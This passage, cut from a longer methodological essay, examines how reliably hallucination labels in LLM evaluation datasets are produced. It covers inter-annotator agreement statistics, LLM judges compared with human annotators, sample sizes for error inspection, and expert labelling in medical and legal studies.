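Any mistakes both annotators made would raise these numbers. A third person could have settled the 29 conflicts in a small fraction of the time it took to label 900 answers. That would have shown how many of the conflicts were the main annotator's mistakes, though not how many mistakes the two annotators shared. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjudicate the labels and that some are probably wrong.

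The lower kappa for TruthfulQA may be related to a length limit that cut off 192 of its 297 answers mid-text, compared with 27 of 300 for TriviaQA. Across all three sets, kappa between the two people was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on cut-off ones, but the intervals overlap, so this difference could be chance. Prevalence doesn't explain the gap in kappa between TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, since the main annotator flagged about 30% of the answers in both.

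When checking claims against outside sources, annotators could also use AI tools, but they couldn't base a label on one alone. Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often annotators went beyond the reference answer, so it's unknown how many labels could share a mistake from the same source.

### Agreement under the wrong definition

Valjakka and colleagues also had seven LLM judges label the 900 answers, once with a faithfulness prompt that ruled out outside knowledge and again with a factual-correctness prompt. The human annotators had judged the answers by factual correctness.

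The agreement between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the main annotator depended heavily on the prompt. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the main annotator considered sound, for a kappa of 0.021. The references were short and Mistral tended to write longer answers, so nearly every answer contained something the reference didn't mention. Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations, for a kappa of 0.619.

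The prompts also differed in layout, because the factual-correctness prompt included a decision tree. To separate the effects of definition and layout, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a short version and a decision-tree version of each definition.

| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Answers flagged, out of 900 | Kappa with the main annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, short | 654 | 0.41 |
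| Faithfulness, decision tree | 703 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness, short | 394 | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness, decision tree | 397 | 0.74 |

The main annotator flagged 401 answers. Changing the definition altered about a third of GPT-5-mini's labels, while changing the layout altered at most a tenth.

The two faithfulness prompts gave the same label to 90.1% of the answers, and the two human annotators agreed 90.3% of the time. The prompts' agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Yet each prompt flagged more than 250 answers that the main annotator considered sound. The labels were fairly reliable, but they measured faithfulness, and the study was about factual correctness. Two prompts for one model aren't independent annotators, but two people can also agree because they follow the same mistaken guideline.

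The human kappa of 0.808 therefore can't show that the Helsinki labels measure factual correctness. The written procedure and its worked examples are better evidence of that, and readers can check the published labels against them.

### One expert checking a machine's labels

Klie and colleagues found that only 16 of 293 papers with automatically produced data reported a human check of the labels. Ten of those 16 gave an error rate, and the rates ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%.

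*CrossHallu*, a study of hallucination detection in Arabic and English, includes a check by one annotator, a bilingual expert. GPT-4o labelled answers from six models on three datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers randomly chose five answers that GPT-4o had flagged and five that it had cleared. The expert labelled these 180 answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with GPT-4o on 164, or 91.1% (95% interval 86.7% to 95.0%).

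Kappa and AC1 were both 0.82. The two statistics always nearly coincide when both annotators flag about half of the answers. GPT-4o had flagged exactly half of this sample by design, and with only 16 disagreements, the expert's flag rate must have been fairly close to half too. The researchers took the match as confirmation that uneven labels hadn't distorted the result, but a near match was bound to occur in a sample this balanced.

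Most answers in the full data are hallucinated, so agreement there could be different. If GPT-4o flags 80% of all answers, for example, the estimate for the full data depends on how many of the 16 disagreements were about answers it had flagged, which *CrossHallu* doesn't report.

| Where the 16 disagreements fell | Agreement if GPT-4o flags 80% | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on answers GPT-4o flagged | 86% | 0.65 |
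| Half on flagged and half on cleared answers | 91% | 0.75 |
| All on answers GPT-4o cleared | 96% | 0.88 |

Balancing the sample was still sensible, because it gave the expert plenty of both kinds of label to check. The researchers would only need to publish the four counts and weight them by how common each label is in the full data.

GPT-4o's accuracy may also differ from its 91.1% agreement with the expert, because the expert could be wrong too. If the expert mislabelled nine answers (5% of the sample), GPT-4o's accuracy would depend on how many of those nine it also got wrong.

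| Expert's mistakes that GPT-4o shared | Answers GPT-4o got wrong | GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of 9 | 7 | 96% |
| 4 of 9 | 15 | 92% |
| All 9 | 25 | 86% |

If GPT-4o shared none of the expert's nine mistakes, it was wrong in only seven of the 16 disagreements. If it shared all nine, it was wrong in all 16 and on nine more answers where the two agreed. GPT-4o could therefore have made anywhere from seven to 25 errors, a range of ten percentage points on top of the sampling error.

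The expert and GPT-4o probably share some mistakes, because they saw the same reference answers. GPT-4o's instructions were to trust the reference even when it contradicted popular belief. That makes sense for questions about common misconceptions, but if a reference is wrong or out of date, the expert and GPT-4o could both choose the wrong label.

Some disagreements might also come from differing definitions. The expert's rule was to count unsupported content as hallucinated, while GPT-4o was prompted to judge whether the answer was factually correct relative to the reference. An answer with a true but unsupported detail could therefore get different labels even if both followed their instructions correctly. Reading the 16 disagreements would show whether this happened.

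### Inspecting a finished dataset

Dataset builders sometimes inspect a sample of their finished labels and report the share they consider correct. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) did this for a dataset of about 104,300 sentences paired with images, each labelled correct or incorrect. They examined 539 sentences about 100 images and judged 97% of the labels right, so they found about 16 errors.

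One source of uncertainty is the size of the sample. Klie and colleagues collected 80 estimates of label error rates from dataset papers, 64 of which came from a sample. The median sample had 200 items, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its choice. If 3% of the inspected labels are wrong, the 95% intervals are:

| Labels inspected | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate |
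| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.7% to 4.9% |

Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it's smaller. They note that this figure is optimistic because it assumes the items are independent.

The 539 sentences in HalDec-Bench exceed that minimum, but they aren't independent, because someone who misreads an image may mislabel several sentences about it. If errors were unrelated within each image, the interval for the error rate would be about 2% to 5%. If all the labels for an image were always right or wrong together, the effective sample size would be 100 and the interval would be about 1% to 9%. The right width is probably somewhere in between, and resampling whole images would give a suitable interval.

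An accuracy of 97% is also less impressive when one label is much more common. About 84% of the sentences in HalDec-Bench are labelled correct, so someone who gave every sentence that label would be right about 84% of the time. If 3% of all labels are wrong, the dataset contains about 3,100 errors. If all of them are hallucinations labelled as correct, about 16% of the hallucinations in the dataset are mislabelled. If they are all correct sentences labelled as incorrect, about 19% of the 16,800 "incorrect" labels are wrong.

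The labelling process makes missed hallucinations a more likely problem than false flags. The builders personally reviewed a sentence if one trusted annotator or two other annotators had marked it incorrect. This review had a good chance of catching a false flag, but a hallucination that nobody noticed didn't trigger it. Inspecting equal numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" labels would have given a separate error rate for each, which the builders could then have combined according to how common the labels are.

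Saito and colleagues also checked labels they had helped to create. They had screened the annotators, reviewed their work after every 200 or so images and settled the ambiguous cases. Their 97% is good evidence that the finished labels match their own understanding of the task, but someone who hadn't been involved might find more to object to.

### Why inspectors can find too few errors

TACRED, the dataset of relations between entities, shows how far off an inspection can be. Its builders inspected 300 labels and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later examined the whole dataset and found 23.9%. The small sample can't explain the difference, although Klie and colleagues present it as a reason to inspect larger samples. Finding about 20 errors in 300 labels gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 10%. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of that size would contain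 about 72 errors and would practically never contain only 20.

The sample may not have been random, the later researchers may have used a stricter standard, or the original inspectors may have missed errors. If the sample was random and the standards were the same, the inspectors must have accepted about 72% of the wrong labels they saw. Inspecting 3,000 labels in the same way would have produced a narrower interval around the same wrong figure.

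Inspectors are more likely to accept a wrong label if they see it before making up their own minds. Most reviewers in the translation study mentioned earlier kept few of the planted error marks, but one kept most of them. Blind labelling avoids this problem because the inspector labels the item without seeing the existing label, and the two are compared afterwards.

A blind inspector decides which label is best, while someone approving a visible label may only decide whether it's defensible. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 answers contains 50 clear mistakes and 100 borderline cases on which careful readers split evenly. A blind inspector who gets all the clear cases right will disagree with about 100 labels (the 50 mistakes and half of the borderline cases), giving an apparent error rate of about 10%. Someone who sees the labels, approves every borderline one and overlooks ten of the clear mistakes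 will report 40 errors, a rate of 4%.

Neither figure is the number of clear mistakes. A better procedure is for the inspector to label each item without seeing the existing label, then compare the two and classify each conflict as a mistake in the dataset, their own mistake or a borderline case. This takes longer than approving existing labels, but 200 labels checked this way may be more useful than 500 quick approvals. Saito and colleagues don't say whether they could see the existing labels when they inspected their 539 sentences.

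### Average quality ratings

Ratings are harder to interpret than error rates. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that marks errors in solutions to maths, science and coding problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, produced the reference labels. Human raters then scored the marked solutions from 1 to 5 on whether the marks were accurate and whether they covered the major errors.

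| Type of problem | Accuracy of marks | Completeness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths and science | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.63 |
| Code | 4.40 | 4.69 | 4.55 |

An average of 4.63 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Perhaps 63% of the scores were 5 and the rest were 4, in which case there were no serious problems, or perhaps about 91% were 5 and the rest were 1. Min and colleagues don't report how many people gave ratings, how many solutions they rated or how well they agreed, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval either.

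The completeness scores need particular caution because raters have to look for major errors that nobody marked, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Help from Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro probably let the raters check solutions they would have struggled with alone, but if Gemini overlooked the same subtle errors as GPT-5 and o3, those errors wouldn't have lowered the score. Asking a few mathematicians to mark 50 solutions from scratch would have given a direct estimate of how many errors the reference labels miss.

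The ratings suggest that people found the marks generally reasonable, and the problems' known final answers provide some independent evidence. A solution counts as free of hallucinations only if the labelling models marked nothing in it and its final answer is correct. Checking the final answer doesn't show where the error is in a wrong solution, or catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

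### A language model as the second annotator

If a second person is too expensive, a language model could label the overlap subset instead, or even the whole dataset. The Helsinki study gives some idea of how well this would work. The table shows the kappa with the main annotator for the second human annotator and for three of the study's best model judges, which all used the factual-correctness prompt with the decision tree.

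| Labeller | Llama answers | Gemma answers | Mistral answers | All complete answers | All cut-off answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.626 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Second human annotator | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On the Llama and Gemma answers, the agreement scores for all three judges fall within the interval for the two people, 0.729 to 0.879. On the Mistral answers, they all fall below it. This comparison is rough because the human interval combines answers from all three models. Over the full 900 answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 112, or 12.4%, for a kappa of about 0.75. The second person disagreed with the main annotator on 9.7% of the overlap subset. Sampling error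 could explain this difference.

Valjakka and colleagues conclude that automated methods agree with a person much less than two people agree with each other. That's clearly true of most methods they tested, but for the three judges in the table, the gap is mainly on longer answers. These judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. A model could therefore be an adequate second annotator for short answers and a poor one for long answers in the same dataset.

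A model's labels can also change between runs. GPT-5-mini labelled the Llama answers twice with the same prompt, and its kappa with the main annotator was 0.756 the first time and 0.811 the second. A researcher who saw only the second result could have concluded that GPT-5-mini was as good as the second human annotator.

A fair test of whether a model can replace an annotator needs at least three people to label the same random sample without seeing one another's labels. It could work like this:

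1. Write the model's prompt using other items, so that nobody adjusts it to match the test labels.
2. Set aside one person's labels and measure how often they match the labels of the other people.
3. Measure how often the model's labels match those same people's labels.
4. Repeat this for each person, and check whether the model does about as well as the person it would replace. The acceptable shortfall should be fixed in advance, taking account of the money saved.
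5. Report the results separately for short and long answers, and for hallucinated and sound ones.

With only two annotators, a researcher can still check whether the model agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other. But if one annotator is careless, it's hard to tell whether the model is as good as a competent annotator or only as good as a careless one.

Passing this test shows that a model labels like a person, which isn't quite the same as labelling correctly. Suppose an annotator is wrong on 5% of answers. A perfect model would agree with that annotator 95% of the time. A model that made half of the annotator's mistakes, and no others, would agree 97.5% of the time despite being less accurate. Someone has to examine the evidence for the answers on which the model and the annotators disagree to find out whether the model is better than the people it might replace.

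A model that isn't good enough to replace a person can still help find a person's mistakes. In the Helsinki data, someone could recheck the 112 answers (about an eighth of the dataset) on which Claude Opus 4.7 and the main annotator disagreed. This would find the main annotator's mistakes except for those that Claude also made. To estimate the number of shared mistakes, the same person could blindly label a random 100 of the 788 answers on which the two agreed. If two of the 100 shared labels were wrong, the best estimate would be about 16 shared mistakes in the 788, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 55.

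### More answers or more labels per answer

Paying for a second or third label on one answer leaves less money for labelling other answers. Klie and colleagues advise dataset builders with a limited budget to weigh extra labels per answer against more labelled answers. The better choice depends on how common hallucinations are and on the kinds of mistakes annotators make.

Suppose a project can collect 900 labels and wants to estimate a model's hallucination rate. It can label 900 answers once, or label 300 answers three times and take the majority vote. Each annotator correctly labels 95% of hallucinated answers and 95% of hallucination-free answers, and the annotators make mistakes independently.

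| True hallucination rate | Use of 900 labels | Average estimate | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 900 answers, one label each | 41.0% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 300 answers, three labels each | 40.1% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 900 answers, one label each | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 300 answers, three labels each | 5.7% | 1.5 |

The typical error combines the bias from wrong labels with the random variation from sampling answers. At a true rate of 40%, a single annotator will miss about 18 hallucinations in 900 answers and wrongly flag about 27 sound answers. These mistakes largely cancel, so the larger sample gives a better estimate.

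At a true rate of 5%, a single annotator will miss about two hallucinations and wrongly flag about 43 sound answers, making the apparent rate nearly double the true one. Labelling more answers wouldn't help, because the share of false flags would stay the same. Majority voting removes most false flags, but would remove far fewer if the annotators tended to wrongly flag the same answers.

A project can collect more labels for some answers than for others. In the Helsinki study, the main annotator provided 900 labels and the second provided 300. Using all 1,200 labels on separate answers would have reduced the standard error of the overall hallucination rate only slightly, from about 1.7 percentage points to 1.4, if the answers were independent. The second annotator's 300 labels gave the researchers all of their evidence about how well two people agree. Labelling a subset of answers twice is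 usually worthwhile, even when labelling every answer twice would not be.

### When one annotator is enough

One annotator can be enough when the task leaves little to judge. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "Lyon", a second annotator adds almost nothing. Readers can also check the label themselves if they have the question, the answer and the reference. The case for a single annotator is weaker if the model answers "Paris, founded in 1887", because the reference doesn't cover the date and the annotator has to notice it and look it up. Comparing answers with the reference also won't reveal errors in the reference itself.

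One careful annotator may be enough to support a modest claim. A researcher needs only one confirmed example to show that a model sometimes invents citations, but estimating how often it does so requires knowing how many invented citations the annotator missed.

A comparison between models can be roughly right even when a fair number of labels are wrong. Suppose two models hallucinate in 40% and 50% of their answers, and an annotator is right on 95% of both hallucinated and sound answers. The annotator will flag 41% and 50%, a difference of 9 points instead of 10. But this depends on the annotator being equally accurate for both models. Suppose instead that both models hallucinate in 40% of their answers, but one writes longer answers, and the annotator catches only 70% of the hallucinated ones. The annotator will flag 41% of the short answers and 31% of the long ones, so the model with longer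 answers will wrongly appear better.

A similar problem affects comparisons between labels made in different ways. Saito and colleagues used their multi-stage process to label captions from eight models, but had one annotator label captions from two others, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. 92.2% of Qwen's sentences were labelled correct, compared with 91.8% of GPT-4o's. The difference in labelling could easily account for a gap that small.

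Errors in one annotator's labels are less likely to explain a large effect than a small one. On the Mistral answers, changing GPT-5.4's prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness reduced its disagreements with the main annotator from 144 to 57. Wrong labels could explain this improvement only if there were at least 44 of them among the main annotator's 300, all on answers where the two prompts gave different results and all favouring the factual correctness prompt. At the overlap subset's rate of disagreement, a second annotator would change only about 29 labels, so the conclusion that the prompt matters is secure. By contrast, GPT-5.4 had 33 disagreements on the Llama answers and Claude Opus 4.7 had 35, so changing two labels could reverse their order.

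The survey by Klie and colleagues also relied on one annotator. Its first author, who had long experience of annotation, read 591 papers, spent more than 100 hours labelling them and went through them several times to correct mistakes. Some results are counts of things that papers explicitly report, such as the 54 that gave an error rate. A few misreadings wouldn't change those counts much, and anyone can check them against the papers. The finding that about 30% of the projects had "subpar" quality management is less secure, because it depends on how one person distinguished "subpar" from "sufficient". Rereading the papers could make the ratings more consistent, but it couldn't show whether another expert would have made the same distinction.

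## What a check by a few experts establishes

An expert can recognise errors that most readers would miss. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, a chatbot listed ulcerative colitis among the possible causes of a teenager's greasy stools. Ulcerative colitis usually doesn't cause them, because it affects the colon and the body absorbs fat earlier in the gut. A reader without medical knowledge would need to search carefully to spot this.

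However knowledgeable one expert is, only a second expert who labels the same answer can show whether they agree. The medical expert who reviewed the colitis answer first found nothing wrong with it, then changed their mind after reading a language model's comment. "Expert-annotated" only describes who labelled a dataset, so readers need separate evidence that the labels are reproducible.

### One expert per subject

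The kappa of 0.92 for *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the Arabic dataset with the answer about Surah al-Hajj, measures agreement between the one expert in each subject and the research assistants who reviewed the labels.

The assistants almost certainly saw the experts' labels. They reviewed the labels along with the marked spans and written explanations, which only hallucinated answers have. Bekhouche and colleagues don't describe any step in which the assistants labelled an answer before seeing the expert's work.

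At the dataset's hallucination rate of 44.7%, a kappa of 0.92 means that the assistants disagreed with about 4% of the labels, or about 160 if they reviewed all 4,000. Suppose they would have disagreed with 10% if they had labelled the answers blind, which would have given a kappa of about 0.80. If the experts' explanations then persuaded them to drop six in ten of those objections, kappa would rise to 0.92. Some of that persuasion would be justified, since an explanation can point to a fact the assistant didn't know. But the 0.92 would then measure how often trained reviewers accept an expert's label.

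The assistants' spans had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.83 with the experts', so the assistants must have changed a fair number of the boundaries rather than approving everything.

Having one expert per subject also makes it hard to compare subjects. Bekhouche and colleagues found hallucinations in 35.3% of history answers and in 46% to 50% of answers on the other three subjects, a statistically significant difference. The model may be more accurate on history, but the history expert may also have been more lenient or written easier questions. The assistants could have made the four experts' standards more alike, but each expert had the final say on disputes in their own subject. A second historian labelling 100 of the history answers blind would help to show whether leniency explains the lower rate.

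The published explanations are better evidence for individual labels than the kappa is, because readers can check them. For example, anyone can look up whether the second place of prostration in Surah al-Hajj is at verse 77.

### Two or three experts from one institution

Having two experts label more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often those two agree, but no more information about how often others in their profession would. If three randomly chosen experts all accept a claim, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would accept it runs from 29% to 100%. With two experts, it runs from 16% to 100%.

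Dataset builders tend to ask colleagues rather than choose experts at random. These colleagues may have trained in the same place, used the same reference works and already discussed the difficult cases. They will probably agree more often than strangers from the same profession, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated the same 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales. The scale closest to a hallucination label was correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence. Its intraclass correlation was 0.20, which means only about a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. Krippendorff's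 alpha for the same scale was 0.07.

These figures probably make the disagreement look worse than it was. Individual ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. If most responses are of similar quality, even small differences between raters will produce a low correlation, much as kappa falls when nearly every answer has the same label.

But some of the disagreement was systematic. One scale rated how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, because C reserved high marks for responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A rated 4.

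Jafari and colleagues see this as a disagreement about values that better measurement can't resolve. A written rule could have settled how to score the responses, but the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about whether it was the right rule. Either way, the results depend on which experts are chosen. Averaged over all the scales, A's ratings were 0.43 points above B's and 0.55 above C's, while B's and C's were only 0.12 apart. Ratings from B and C alone would have given little sign that another psychiatrist might score the responses as high as A did.

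### Searching for errors and then reviewing them

Cecil and Freedman separated finding possible errors from deciding whether they were real. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of them, the chatbot had instructions to insert a factual error. They divided the answers into sections at line breaks. Their main analysis covers 1,741 sections that made a factual claim and had at least two annotators.

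The first-pass annotators were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They marked sections they thought were false or misjudged certainty, risk or urgency. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.15. They disagreed on 402 sections and agreed on 1,339, but unanimously marked only six of those as wrong.

Next, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as an LLM judge and looked for further errors. The researchers then sent 834 sections to adjudicators.

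| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
| --- | --- |
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge found an error | 389 |
| Everyone missed an error that the chatbot had probably inserted | 35 |
| First-pass annotators found an error and the judge didn't | 8 |

Every section went to at least one medical expert and at least one fact-checker, all of them new people recruited online. The medical experts relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for a source. Both groups also read the comments that the annotators and the judge had written about possible errors.

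The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). Cecil and Freedman combined each group's rulings with the unanimous first-pass labels to make two sets of reference labels. An individual first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors in the medical experts' set and 20% of those in the fact-checkers' set. With recall this low, a majority vote would have removed many of the errors that at least one annotator found.

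| First-pass group | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students | 22% | 89% |
| Medical experts | 12% | 80% |

The table uses the medical experts' set, but the recall ranking is the same with the fact-checkers' set. The medical experts' recall may be low partly because they didn't have to look anything up, while students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer. The comparison isn't a fair test of expertise because the groups labelled different sections, but it suggests that hiring experts is a poor substitute for having annotators check their sources.

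### Why 81% agreement gave an alpha of 0.05

Two medical experts adjudicated 114 of the sections, and two fact-checkers adjudicated 203.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Neither found an error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Observed agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Of the medical experts' 228 labels, 202 (89%) were "error". Two labels drawn at random from this pool would match about 80% of the time, or in about 91 of 114 sections. The experts' labels matched in 92. Fact-checkers agreed less often, but they found no error in more sections, so less agreement would be expected by chance.

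Two different situations would produce the medical experts' results. All 114 sections may have contained errors, with each expert recognising 89% of them. Or experts may call 89% of sections wrong whenever somebody has raised a concern, valid or not. If the experts' decisions were otherwise unrelated, either situation would lead to about 90 sections where both experts found an error, one or two where neither did, and 23 where they disagreed.

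Neither the low alpha nor the 81% therefore shows whether the rulings were right or wrong. Cecil and Freedman could have told the two cases apart by including sections that adjudicators had good reason to consider sound, with equally plausible comments attached. The share of those sections that experts called wrong would have measured how often they accepted false alarms.

Annotators can give the same label while disagreeing about a claim, and their written explanations show this. One answer included the claim that cystic fibrosis typically requires 200% to 300% of normal calories. A fact-checker called this an overstatement, citing a children's hospital leaflet that gave a figure of 30% to 50% more calories for many teenagers. The medical expert thought that many children do need two to three times the usual intake. Both labelled the section wrong because it also contained other errors.

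Another answer stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of these effects and ruled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert accepted it as a possible complication. Across all 834 sections, the two kinds of adjudicator agreed about 73% of the time.

### The LLM judge's precision

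If the 1,339 unanimous first-pass labels are taken as correct, GPT-5's precision as a judge was only 2%. It found five of the six errors, but it also flagged a few hundred sections that every annotator had cleared. When Cecil and Freedman compared the same flags with the adjudicated labels, its precision was 90%.

Adjudicators ruled that most of the judge's apparent false alarms were real errors. The adjudicated sets also include contested sections that the first comparison left out, and many of those sections contained errors the judge had flagged.

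The 90% is probably too favourable, because the judge helped build the labels it was scored on. Its flags determined which sections adjudicators saw, and its comments gave them reasons to find an error. An error that only a different judge would have found could still be labelled "correct". Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each. Median precision was 81% to 83%, and median recall 59% to 74%. Some new flags counted as false alarms may have been real errors that no adjudicator had reviewed, so the judge's true precision could be higher than in these runs.

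### How many errors did the annotators really miss?

The adjudicators used a broader definition of an error than the first-pass annotators. First-pass guidelines said that checking references wasn't part of the task, while the medical adjudicators were told to count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Among the sections that medical experts ruled wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. If all of these sections were outside the original task and first-pass annotators had found none of them, individual recall on the remaining sections would be about 37% instead of 21%.

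The instructions also encouraged the two groups to expect different things. First-pass annotators read that many, if not most, sections would be accurate, while adjudicators read that earlier reviewers had noticed issues with the section they were reviewing.

Comments also had a considerable effect. Before considering them, the medical experts judged that the section contained an error in 65% of cases, and couldn't tell without doing research in another 12%. Experts who hadn't found an error then had to judge the section again, "assuming the comments are correct". This raised the share of error rulings to 85%, and nearly all the cases that had needed research were now ruled errors.

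An expert who can't judge a claim and has to assume the criticism is correct can hardly avoid calling the claim an error. Those rulings mostly reflect the opinion of the annotator or language model that wrote the criticism. If only the initial error rulings counted, and first-pass annotators had found none of the other errors, their recall would be about 27%. Even the initial rulings may not be fully independent, because experts could go back and change them.

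Each of these adjustments on its own leaves individual recall well below half. Recall is also 20% when measured against the fact-checkers' rulings, which had to cite a source where possible. A bias in the other direction inflates measured recall, because most sections that the annotators and the judge all accepted never reached an adjudicator, so any errors in them are not counted. The exact figure is uncertain, but the conclusion that one careful reading misses many errors in long medical answers is fairly secure.

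### Re-checking MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman also tested whether the problem was specific to their own annotators. They used an existing dataset from *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), which has 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adult mental health. Practising clinicians wrote the 108 questions, and five models answered each one (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). Clinical experts labelled the answers, but most had only one annotator.

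The researchers ran GPT-5 on MedExpert and gave medical experts 124 sections where its label conflicted with the dataset's.

| Sections | Ruled wrong | Ruled sound | Share ruled wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 flagged by GPT-5 but unmarked in MedExpert | 51 | 14 | 78% |
| 59 marked in MedExpert but not flagged by GPT-5 | 32 | 27 | 54% |

The adjudicators accepted 78% of GPT-5's additional flags. This figure doesn't measure the share of errors that MedExpert's annotators missed or the dataset's error rate. Estimating either would require reviewing a random sample that included sections nobody had flagged.

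Some of the 51 errors clearly mattered. One answer called mild bleeding normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus. The adjudicator considered this a major error, and GPT-5's comment was that vaginal bleeding is a reason to contact a clinician. The same answer wrongly described the patient's feet as being in stirrups during the test, an error unlikely to hurt anyone. MedExpert's annotators were focusing on errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed the stirrups and ignored them. Cecil and Freedman say their results shouldn't be read as an audit of MedExpert under its original definition.

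In the other 59 sections, adjudicators rejected 27 of the errors that MedExpert's experts had marked. One expert had objected that a pregnancy scan can't detect every abnormality, but the answer hadn't claimed it could. Differences in definition may explain some of these rejections too, and these sections were more doubtful than most because GPT-5 had disagreed with their labels. Still, clinical experts disagreed in both directions, so adding the missed errors to MedExpert's labels wouldn't be enough to correct them.

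### Lawyers checking summaries of the law

*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal language processing either use one annotator or don't report how well their annotators agreed.

In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues gave three chatbot models 100 everyday legal problems, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn, and asked for a summary of a relevant law. Two of the researchers, both lawyers with practising experience, looked up each law and compared it with the summary. They rated a summary accurate if it was right in "all essential respects", a minor hallucination if it was right in "most", and a major hallucination otherwise. For example, one model correctly stated that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, which they rated a minor hallucination.

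Both lawyers labelled 216 of the 900 responses, and only one lawyer labelled each of the other 684. Kappa was 0.66 on 201 of the 216, after excluding 15 where the model had found no applicable law. If the labels were as frequent in these 201 responses as in the full data, the lawyers agreed on about 78% of them and gave different labels to about 44. Curran and colleagues don't describe any process for resolving disagreements or report how many were only about whether an error was minor or major.

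The main result was a hallucination rate of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Differences in strictness between the two lawyers are unlikely to explain the gap between cities, because each lawyer labelled an equal share of the responses from every city. Dividing the work this way is a cheap and effective precaution when a project can't afford to label everything twice.

The design doesn't protect against a bias that both lawyers share. All the study's authors worked at the University of Melbourne. If the lawyers knew Australian law best, they might have caught more errors in the Sydney responses. For this to explain the whole gap, they would have had to overlook errors in about 16 more of every 100 responses for Los Angeles than for Sydney. That seems unlikely when the responses can be compared with the text of the law, but a Californian lawyer could test for this bias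 by relabelling a sample.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a larger overlap for a related task. A language model extracted the legal issues and citations from Italian tax judgments, and two people with doctorates in tax law annotated 50 judgments as a check. Both annotated 20 of them independently, and they divided the other 30. They had written the guidelines together using other judgments. This was good preparation, but it gave them a shared understanding that an outsider would have to get from the written rules. Agreement with a third tax lawyer who had only read the guidelines would be better evidence that the rules are clear.

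*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,414 Chinese legal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a checklist of possible errors for each task, and legal experts then checked every entry for factual correctness, fit with the benchmark's categories and redundancy. These checks can remove a bad entry, but they do not test whether the checklist is missing an important error.

### Clinical studies with high and low agreement

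Experts sometimes agree more than Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators did. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters looked for hallucinations in 1,876 responses from seven models. They reached a kappa of 0.906 and settled 81 disputed cases by discussion. These figures are consistent with every response having been labelled twice, since 81 disagreements in 1,876 responses would give a kappa of about 0.91 at the study's hallucination rate of 37%.

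The discussions can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude hallucinated in 57 responses and Gemini in 168, and reversing all 81 decisions wouldn't close the gap of 111. But the discussions could have affected which model came first. The other five models averaged 92 hallucinated responses, so at least one of them was within 35 of Claude.

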